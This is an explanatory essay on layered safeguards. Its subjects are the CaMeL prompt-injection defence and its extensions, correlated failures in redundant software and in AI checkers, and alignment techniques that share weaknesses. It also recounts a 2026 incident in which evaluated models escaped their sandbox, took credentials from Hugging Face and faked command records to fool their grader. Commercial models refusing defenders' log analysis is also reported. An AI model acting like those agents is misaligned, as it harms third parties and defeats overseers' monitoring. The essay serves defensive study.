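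Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities usually turned out smaller than the ones they replaced, because capabilities took the place of many separate mechanisms. His company sold such a system, so he had a financial interest in the comparison. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that ordinary access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks. Even with capabilities, a deputy that holds several may use the wrong one, or it may write harmful data to a file it is allowed to change.

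### CaMeL and the hijacked model

AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and databases, are unusually easy to turn into confused deputies. An agent receives both its instructions and its data as text, so if a web page contains the sentence "forward the user's messages to this address", the agent may do so. Training has reduced this problem, called indirect prompt injection, but has not eliminated it.

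In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a defence called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assumed that any text a model reads might hijack it, and put the enforcement of permissions outside the model. CaMeL has four parts. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as web pages, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Finally, security policies specify which labels are acceptable for each tool. (CaMeL's designers call the labels capabilities. They are attached to data, whereas Hardy's give a program the right to use an object.)

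A task from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, shows how the parts fit together. A user asks for a summary of all the job applicants' details, to go to Julie on the messaging service Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. With one CaMeL agent, the task would run like this:

1. The privileged model writes a program with three steps: fetch the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to Julie.
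2. The interpreter fetches the records and labels them as coming from the database. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the records, including the planted instruction. It may well be taken in, but it can't send anything, so the worst it can do is return a bad summary.
4. Before the interpreter sends the summary, it checks the policy on whether Julie may read applicants' data. It never sends an email, because the program has no such step.

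The planted text may still change what the summary contains. It can't add an action to the plan.

This protection makes agents less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original system completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel jobs. Later tests by other groups gave lower figures. In tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. The three results come from different models and set-ups, so they don't show a decline over time.

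Some of the apparent security comes from agents that don't complete their tasks, because an agent that does less is harder to misuse. *MetaPermit* (2026) traced much of CaMeL's low attack rate to cases in which the agent took valid steps but stopped before completing the task.

CaMeL seems to reduce task success less as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data and so can't add a step when a result shows that one is needed.

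### What happened when others extended it

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the Julie task with three agents, each under CaMeL. One queried the database, one sent messages, and a coordinator gave orders to both. The attack succeeded even though each agent followed its own rules. The coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its order to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that order as a trusted request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email to the attacker. This is Hardy's problem with text in place of a file name, since the message combined the user's authority with the attacker's words.

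The remedy was to give every message between agents separate parts for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the new scheme. The 12.9% average comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL or the new scheme. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks are weak, since attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model in a large public contest.

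In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, adapted it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is difficult because the privileged model must plan without seeing the screen. To cover whatever might appear, each plan had about forty branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps to a plan, but could choose among the steps already there. For example, most plans include closing any cookie notice, so an advertisement that looked like one could get the agent to click on it and visit the attacker's site.

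Policies are little help when an agent acts by clicking, because a click has no fixed meaning. The same click might close a notice or delete a file. *INFUSE* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style control for agents that run shell commands did not measurably reduce attacks. A similar difficulty may explain this result, since one shell command can do almost anything, so a rule about which tool an agent may use restricts very little. The finding applies only to that adaptation, not to CaMeL in general.

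Garby and colleagues found two gaps in the interpreter's labelling. The first is that the interpreter labels a value as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it. Suppose a program marks a bank customer as rich, then removes the mark if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the mark doesn't change, so the interpreter leaves it public, even though anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. The second gap is a loop that retries failed runs. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and with enough retries an attacker can collect all of it, much as Lampson's service signalled through file locks.

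Garby and colleagues then built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that its labels follow the data everywhere, apart from explicit exceptions that a reviewer can find. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and was about as useful as CaMeL with its policies off. The proof also helps against a privileged model with a hostile aim of its own, a threat that CaMeL's original design mostly left aside. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest and that the privileged model is trying to carry it out. A hostile model could write a hostile program, leaving only the policies to stop it. Garby and colleagues showed that even a fully compromised model can't break the policies in their system, provided that its program uses none of the exceptions.

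*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that makes this harder assumption. The testers insert the harmful action themselves, as if the model had already turned malicious, and check whether the permission layer stops it. This kind of test is better for the tank because its owners are worried about the scheduler's own aims as well as what it reads.

### Harm within the rules

The two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent were runs of the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. The task required the agent to have permission to pay whoever the file named. CaMeL failed on the same task in its designers' own tests, and they classed the attack as outside what the system is meant to prevent. Blocking it would require either a rule against payments based on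 files, which would make the task impossible, or some judgement about whether the payment looks suspicious. The tank's scheduler has the same sort of permission when it chooses temperatures between 20 and 110°C.

Another task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, using any tool. That was a reasonable interpretation of the request, but it gave whoever wrote the file control of the agent.

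Permissions also depend on knowing who is making the request, and passwords can be guessed or stolen. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second. Longer passwords prevent this, but they don't help when an engineer types one into a fake login page. Passwords that expire or work only once limit how long a stolen one is useful, but a thief who has the engineer's password on the afternoon when the engineer is allowed to load code can still load it.

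Access rules also accumulate exceptions. Hardy's company kept adding conditions under which a program could open a file. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some working program. When he last wrote out the rule, it needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tallam and Miller expect the same problem with CaMeL in a company with hundreds of tools, since every tool needs its own policy. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass two radiation monitors when leaving the vault area. On Thursdays the building next door released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive monitor, so the staff switched it off, and every insider knew that Thursday was the day to smuggle material out.

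Asking a person to approve each exception works only while the person is paying attention. Tallam and Miller worry that people who see too many requests will approve them without reading, and suggest sorting actions by how much harm they could do. On the tank, settings up to 90°C might go through automatically, higher ones might need an operator's approval, and new code would still need two signatures. The approver also needs to know what they are approving. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, even when the step that mattered came much earlier.

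The permission system is itself worth attacking, because whoever controls it can grant any permission. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can read a file, one has to check whether O'Hara is on the list of people who may read it, whether O'Hara can change that list, and whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may change it. On the tank, whoever administers the gateway ultimately controls the permissions. If that person can also reset the production manager's password and has a spare key to the cut-out's cabinet, then the gateway, the second signature and the lock all depend on one employee.

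## How much safety does each extra layer buy?

Three safeguards are worth little more than one against an employee who can defeat all three. The value of an extra layer depends on how often it fails and how often it fails at the same time as the others.

Suppose the tank has a coded limit, a thermal cut-out and a relief valve, and each fails in one overheating out of ten. (Real devices do much better, but one in ten keeps the arithmetic simple.) Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that knowing about one tells you nothing about the others. In 1,000 overheatings, the coded limit fails 100 times. The cut-out fails in 10 of those 100, and the valve in one of those 10. All three fail together one time in a thousand:

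0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The second and third numbers in this calculation should be the chance that a layer fails *when the earlier ones already have*, so mediocre layers may not combine into a very safe system. Suppose one electrician maintains all three layers and in some years skips the checks. If the limit fails, it is more likely to be one of those years, so the other layers are more likely to fail too. If the cut-out fails in half of those cases, and the valve fails in eight out of ten of the cases where both have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or one in 25. Each layer, judged alone over many years, could still fail only one time in ten.

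### Two cut-outs from the same factory

Engineers often allow for shared causes with a single number, the beta factor. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. (A channel is one complete copy of the protection.)

Suppose the owners fit two identical cut-outs, either of which can cut the heater's power. Each fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a bad batch of discs. The beta factor is then 0.1, and the calculation goes like this:

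1. The shared causes have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and they disable both cut-outs at once.
2. Each cut-out also fails from causes of its own, with probability 0.009. Both do so by coincidence with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
3. The total is 0.001081, or about 0.0011.

If the two cut-outs failed independently, the risk of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The true risk is about eleven times as high, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared causes, which a third identical cut-out would not reduce. With three, the total is 0.001 + 0.009³, still about 0.001. The third cut-out lowers the risk by only 7%, whereas it would lower it a hundredfold if failures were independent. The owners would do better to buy the second cut-out from another factory. If that halved the beta factor, the risk would fall to about 0.0006.

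Littlewood cites data with beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4, which give the two cut-outs a joint failure probability between 0.0008 and 0.004. He also questions whether a single number is adequate. Better quality control might remove the faults unique to each device but leave the shared ones, which would raise the beta factor even as the devices improved. He found little hard evidence for or against this.

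### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so they fail on the same inputs. In the 1970s Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently.

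In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar points, check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed for every student so that they would not remove the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

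Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average one failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Knight and Leveson calculated how many coincident failures to expect if the 27 programs failed independently. For a given input, they multiplied the programs' chances of success to get the chance that none fails, added the chance that exactly one fails, and subtracted the total from 1 to get the chance that two or more fail. Over a million inputs, this gives about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The standard deviation, which measures the usual random variation, is about 11. The observed 1,255 is a hundred standard deviations too high, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

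Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. A shared teacher can't explain this, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities.

Avižienis and some of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for several years. They blamed what they called a "casual programming process" and thought the testing inadequate. In a study at their own university, UCLA, six teams had produced 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued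 that UCLA's 64-page specification had dictated so much of the design that the versions could hardly differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, co-written by one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

The reply is convincing about independence, but the experiment did not show that extra versions are useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that it did. On average, a single program failed with probability 0.0007 and a vote among three with probability 0.00004, which is about 17 times better. If failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add two versions, but would have underestimated the failure probability by a factor of nearly 40. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the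 three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Hard cases and different methods

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why programmers who work separately would still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Imagine everybody who might write the program, and call the share of them who would get a particular input wrong the difficulty of that input. If the difficulty is θ, two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

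(average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer if failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative and is zero only if practically every input is equally hard, so even perfect separation between the teams does not make failures independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. The probability that both land tails is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26. This is higher than the 0.25 given by multiplying one half by one half, because a tail on the first coin makes it slightly more likely that the 0.6 condition applies.

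The gap grows when a few cases are very hard. Suppose that 99% of the tank's overheatings are ordinary, and a coded check misses one in 1,000 of them. The other 1% happen while the controller is restarting, and a check misses half of those. The average miss rate is about 0.006. If two checks written by different programmers failed independently, they would both miss with probability 0.000036. Instead, they would both miss with probability 0.0025, about seventy times as often, and nearly always during a restart.

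Adding versions helps in most of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, but slowly. In one, five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with realistic coincident failures it takes seventeen. A majority vote can even do harm. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a single program has a 40% chance of getting it right, but a vote among many programs is almost certain to be wrong.

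Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, replied with a more hopeful version of the model. Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. If two teams have to use different methods, A and B, an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The chance that both fail becomes

(average θ for A) × (average θ for B) + covariance of the two

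The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

The tank's owners could replace the second coded check with the thermal cut-out, whose metal disc is unaffected when the controller restarts. The disc has its own hard cases, such as a liquid that heats so fast that the steel wall lags behind it. Suppose these make up a different 1% of overheatings, and the disc misses half of them and one in 1,000 of the rest. Its average miss rate is then the same as the coded check's, but the probability that the disc and the remaining coded check both miss an overheating is 0.000011. That is about a third of what it would be if their misses were independent, and less than a two-hundredth of the probability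 for two coded checks.

Nobody knows the covariance beforehand, and measuring the failure rate of the whole combination takes far too long. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that the owners would need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that the protection fails less than once in 1,000 demands. At one full test a week, that would take 88 years.

Forced differences also have a drawback. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of several aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between software and system engineers, an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one kind of processor.

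### What nuclear regulators require

A reactor's protection system usually has several redundant channels. When each channel was a separate set of relays, the main worry was that parts would wear out. When digital channels all run the same program, software errors "could defeat the redundancy achieved by hardware architecture", according to the NRC's draft guidance for its reviewers (2015).

The regulator makes the applicant look for shared causes of failure. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (instrumentation and control), the applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, and analyse each common-cause failure that the assessment postulates. The effort should match the system's importance to safety. The usual remedy for a dangerous common-cause failure is a second means of protection that the same failure is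 unlikely to disable. At Sizewell B in England, for instance, a hardwired system backs up the software-based one.

The rules have become more flexible. In the NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), the staff asked the commissioners to accept risk-based arguments, including that a plant needs no diverse automatic backup. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) is the current manual for reviewers of these assessments. A risk-based approach saves money where a second system would add little safety, but it relies more on probability estimates, which are least reliable for the rare, shared failures at issue.

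The guidance covers common failures "due to latent design defects", which are design mistakes that stay hidden until a chance event exposes them, but an attacker can expose them deliberately.

### When an adversary chooses the case

The formulas above average over all the situations that a system may meet, but an attacker can bring about the worst one.

The chance that two coded checks both miss an overheating is 0.0025 because restarts are rare. If an attacker can restart the controller at will, that chance rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a hundred times higher. Software also tends to fail the same way each time it is given the same input. In Knight and Leveson's test of a million inputs, eight programs failed together on two of them. An ordinary user would meet one of those two inputs about once in 500,000 tries, but an attacker who found one could send it every time.

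Layers that use different methods hold up better. With the coded check and the cut-out, an attacker who restarts the controller has a 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 chance of defeating both. To bring that back to 0.25, the attacker would also have to heat the liquid faster than the steel can respond, which is impossible with a small heater. So when assessing a pair of layers, it is useful to ask whether anyone could create the conditions that defeat both at once. The answer depends on what the attacker can reach, and can't be found in records of past failures.

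An attacker may not need the layers to fail at the same moment either. Suppose the attacker has a one-in-ten chance each month of defeating each of three layers. If somebody inspects and repairs all three at the end of every month, the attacker has to defeat them all in the same month, which has about a 1% chance of happening within a year. If nobody inspects them, defeated layers stay defeated, and the chance that all three are down by the end of the year is 37%. A fourth uninspected layer would only lower that to 27%, so regular inspection reduces the risk more here than adding a layer.

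Feedback helps the attacker in a similar way. Suppose a door has two combination locks with 1,000 settings each. If each lock clicks when it opens, a thief can solve the first and then the second, in at most 2,000 tries. If the door gives no sign until both are right, the thief may need a million. The tank's gateway should therefore not tell the scheduler which of its checks rejected a request. (The engineers need to know, so the gateway should write the reason to a log that the scheduler can't read.)

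Many weak layers are useless against a strong opponent if the same skill defeats them all. Somebody who can get through one office firewall can probably get through five of the same make in an afternoon. Layers add more safety when each requires something different from the attacker. To overheat the tank, an attacker on the network might need a flaw in the gateway, a person willing to bridge the cut-out, and a way to disable the relief valve. An AI model might find the flaw in an hour, but it would still have to wait for a technician to reach the cabinet.

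A layer that eventually fails can still delay an attacker and reveal the attack, as happened when Triton's faulty code tripped the safety controllers. If each of three layers independently has a 30% chance of raising an alarm during an attack, the attacker has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of getting past all three unnoticed. The alarms help only if somebody acts on them before the attack is complete. Alarms can also fail for a shared reason. If one tired person reads all of them, three may be no better than one.

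### AI models as layers

Owners who worry about an AI scheduler can cheaply add a second AI model to check its work, and a third to check the second, but the evidence so far is that models often make the same mistakes. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI models in place of students. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they made 69 attempts, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, they counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Among the pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, more than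 half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from the same mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many models calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is not always the smallest one that contains them, and it can be enormous if the points are nearly in a line. This is the kind of hard case that Eckhardt and Lee described.

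Voting still reduced failures, from 387 in a million for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence yet for N-version programming with coding agents. Much of the gain came from one very bad program, which was responsible for more than half of all the failures and was usually outvoted by the other two in its group. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting protects well against one unusually bad version, but much less against a mistake that most versions share.

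Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at answers to test questions from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The owners may therefore gain less than they hope from buying the checker from another company. Both studies concern honest mistakes, so they don't show whether a second model would overlook a plan that the first had designed to cause harm.

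The methods that developers use to make models safe may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven such techniques. They start from the same sort of arithmetic as the three layers on the tank: ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion if they were independent, and one time in ten if they always failed together. To see which is closer to the truth, they listed seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

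- **Cost:** developers won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** models that should check each other cooperate against people.
- **Spillover:** training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
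- **Grading:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The table gives their ratings.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | Capability, deception, spillover, grading, generalisation |
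| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, spillover, grading, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to, say, honesty | Deception, generalisation |
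| Scientist AI | Developers build a model that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the result | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Combining them therefore adds little protection against, for example, a deceptive model. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each addresses most of the other's weaknesses. Both are still vulnerable to bad generalisation, as is every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

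The two researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, without measured failure rates, and they call the analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. For iterated amplification, they rule out deception and collusion in their table but write in the text that models may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and other controls that work on a model from outside, though they expect such controls to be valuable because they are so different from the techniques rated. The tank's cut-out is an extreme case of such a control, since none of the seven conditions affects a metal disc.

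Dung and Mai published the final version in July 2026. By then Foom, an online magazine, had interviewed Dung, who said there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. A reader objected that correlations don't matter when the opponent is intelligent, because it can make failures coincide when they normally wouldn't. Foom's writer agreed the criticism was valid.

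The objection is right that a correlation measured over ordinary use, like the 60% in Kim and colleagues' study, doesn't predict how often a hostile model would get past a checker. But the layers' shared weaknesses are still worth studying. A deceptive model can use the same ability to defeat both human feedback and AI feedback. To defeat AI feedback and a thermal cut-out, it would need two quite different abilities, including a way to physically tamper with the cut-out. A list of shared weaknesses shows which layers the same attack could defeat, which is useful to defenders and attackers alike.

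### When another layer makes things worse

So far, an extra layer has at worst wasted money, except for the majority vote on very hard inputs. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that an extra layer can also cause accidents. In a complicated system whose parts affect each other quickly, each safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest in its own ways. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where the builders added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor late in the design as a precaution against a meltdown. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

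Software safeguards have the same problem, and they often run with more privilege. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Part of that software ran inside the kernel, where it could watch everything and was hard for attackers to switch off. This made it part of the trusted computing base of every program on the machine.

Scott Sagan, who later co-wrote the guide to insider threats, took Perrow's argument further. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a backup for the American radar station at Thule, Greenland, which was there to detect Soviet missiles. A bomber circled nearby so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 the bomber, which carried four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base.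 If it had hit the station, both would have gone silent at once, which would have looked like an attack.

In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan set out three ways in which extra safeguards can backfire.

The first is that they may add a shared weakness. Suppose the owners want more people to watch the tank and give ten of them a key to the cut-out's cabinet. If each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is nearly 10%. (This applies when any one key opens the cabinet. A rule that needs two keys works the other way.)

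The second is shirking. A person who knows that a colleague will also check the work may check it less carefully. A reviewer working alone might miss 10% of the dangerous mistakes in new code, while each of two reviewers might miss 35% because the other is there. If their misses are independent, about 12% of the mistakes get past both, so adding the second reviewer makes the review slightly worse.

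The third is that people take more risks when they feel protected. The booster joints on the space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals, and the belief that the second would hold if the first failed made it easier to approve the launch on a very cold morning in 1986. Both seals failed, and all seven astronauts died. The tank's owners might similarly decide that a cut-out lets them raise the highest permitted setting from 110 to 114°C, or hand the schedule to a model they would not otherwise have trusted.

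A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts drew a more optimistic lesson from studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people there constantly checked each other's work, and that serious accidents were rarer than Perrow's theory would suggest. But those crews practise all the time and quickly see the results of their mistakes, unlike someone guarding against an attack that may never come.

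On the whole, the evidence supports using extra versions of software. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions did better on average than single programs. They also knew of no catastrophe that anyone had blamed on software design faults in safety-critical systems that used the method. They added that this does not show whether the money would have achieved more elsewhere.

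Neither Perrow's cases nor Sagan's show how often safeguards do harm, because both men chose accidents and near misses in which a safeguard had done harm. Their arguments apply much more strongly to some layers than to others. A relief valve on its own pipe has almost no way to interfere with the cut-out, and it works just as well with the cut-out there. A second reviewer, a monitoring program with full privileges or an AI model that checks another can cause all the problems that Perrow and Sagan describe. If the owners add one of these, they can guard against shirking by occasionally slipping known mistakes into the code and counting how many each reviewer catches. They can guard against the third problem by leaving the highest setting at 110°C.

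## What did the AI containment failures of 2026 show?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI models with a test called ExploitGym when the models got past their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. The models took credentials and some internal data, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with its public models and datasets.

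The case offers rare evidence of how several layers of safeguards performed against an internal adversary. Some safeguards were running when the models got out. OpenAI had switched others off for the test or had never extended them to it, and the company had continued despite receiving warnings.

### The layers at OpenAI

Each model worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, behind controls that restricted outgoing connections. OpenAI also meant to keep the models from communicating with one another, but all of them could reach a shared internal service for installing software. The barrier between the models and the internet and the barrier between the models themselves both depended on this service, so the two layers shared a weakness. OpenAI concluded in its August technical report that cutting off direct internet access is not enough when shared services can provide an indirect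 path.

OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and replies in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. This left the sandbox holding very capable models with few other restraints. The models also ran with short, generic standing instructions, without the fuller instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for its customers.

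Those production settings can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This is the company's own finding, from an evaluation that it created after the incident, and its technical report calls the experiments preliminary. (The report credits the result to ChatGPT's settings in one place and to those of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another.)

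Even a 100-fold reduction in the number of agents taking part in an attack would not guarantee containment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents, each a separate run of a model, took part in the attack. A hundredth of that is seven, which might be enough for a break-in. But many of the 700 joined after finding others already at work, so a much smaller group might never have started the attack.

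OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that models under evaluation run on a separate system that nobody monitors by default.

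OpenAI says that the monitors it was using in late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is also OpenAI's own finding. By late August, it had used hindsight from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the July version might have done worse.

Monitors also need correct information about what they are monitoring, as Schneider pointed out, and in this case the monitored models wrote some of that information. The models were open about their plans in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, but they did try to deceive the program they thought would grade them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records of commands, though the fakes they found were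 small experiments and easy to spot.

### Three warnings

A page to the security team helps only if somebody then stops the test, and OpenAI had already had chances to do that:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents getting internet access that they should not have had. The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of those messages.
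- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

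OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Raftari (2026) compares the year's incidents in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and calls this "detection without decisive escalation". Detection worked at least in part, but it wasn't connected to anything that would stop the run. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but somebody would probably have had to explain the agents' behavior before testing could resume.

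### Who stopped the attack

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems. Its security software used a language model to separate real signals from routine noise, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

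OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network led to a separate investigation, which the company linked to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own infrastructure. The last layer of containment therefore belonged to the victim, which did not know it was serving that role.

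Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack, but the commercial models they tried first refused. The models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. It advises defenders to have such a model ready before they need one, though it does not conclude that the filters are a mistake.

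### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report is the best outside evidence about what the agents did, but it contains much less about the safeguards.

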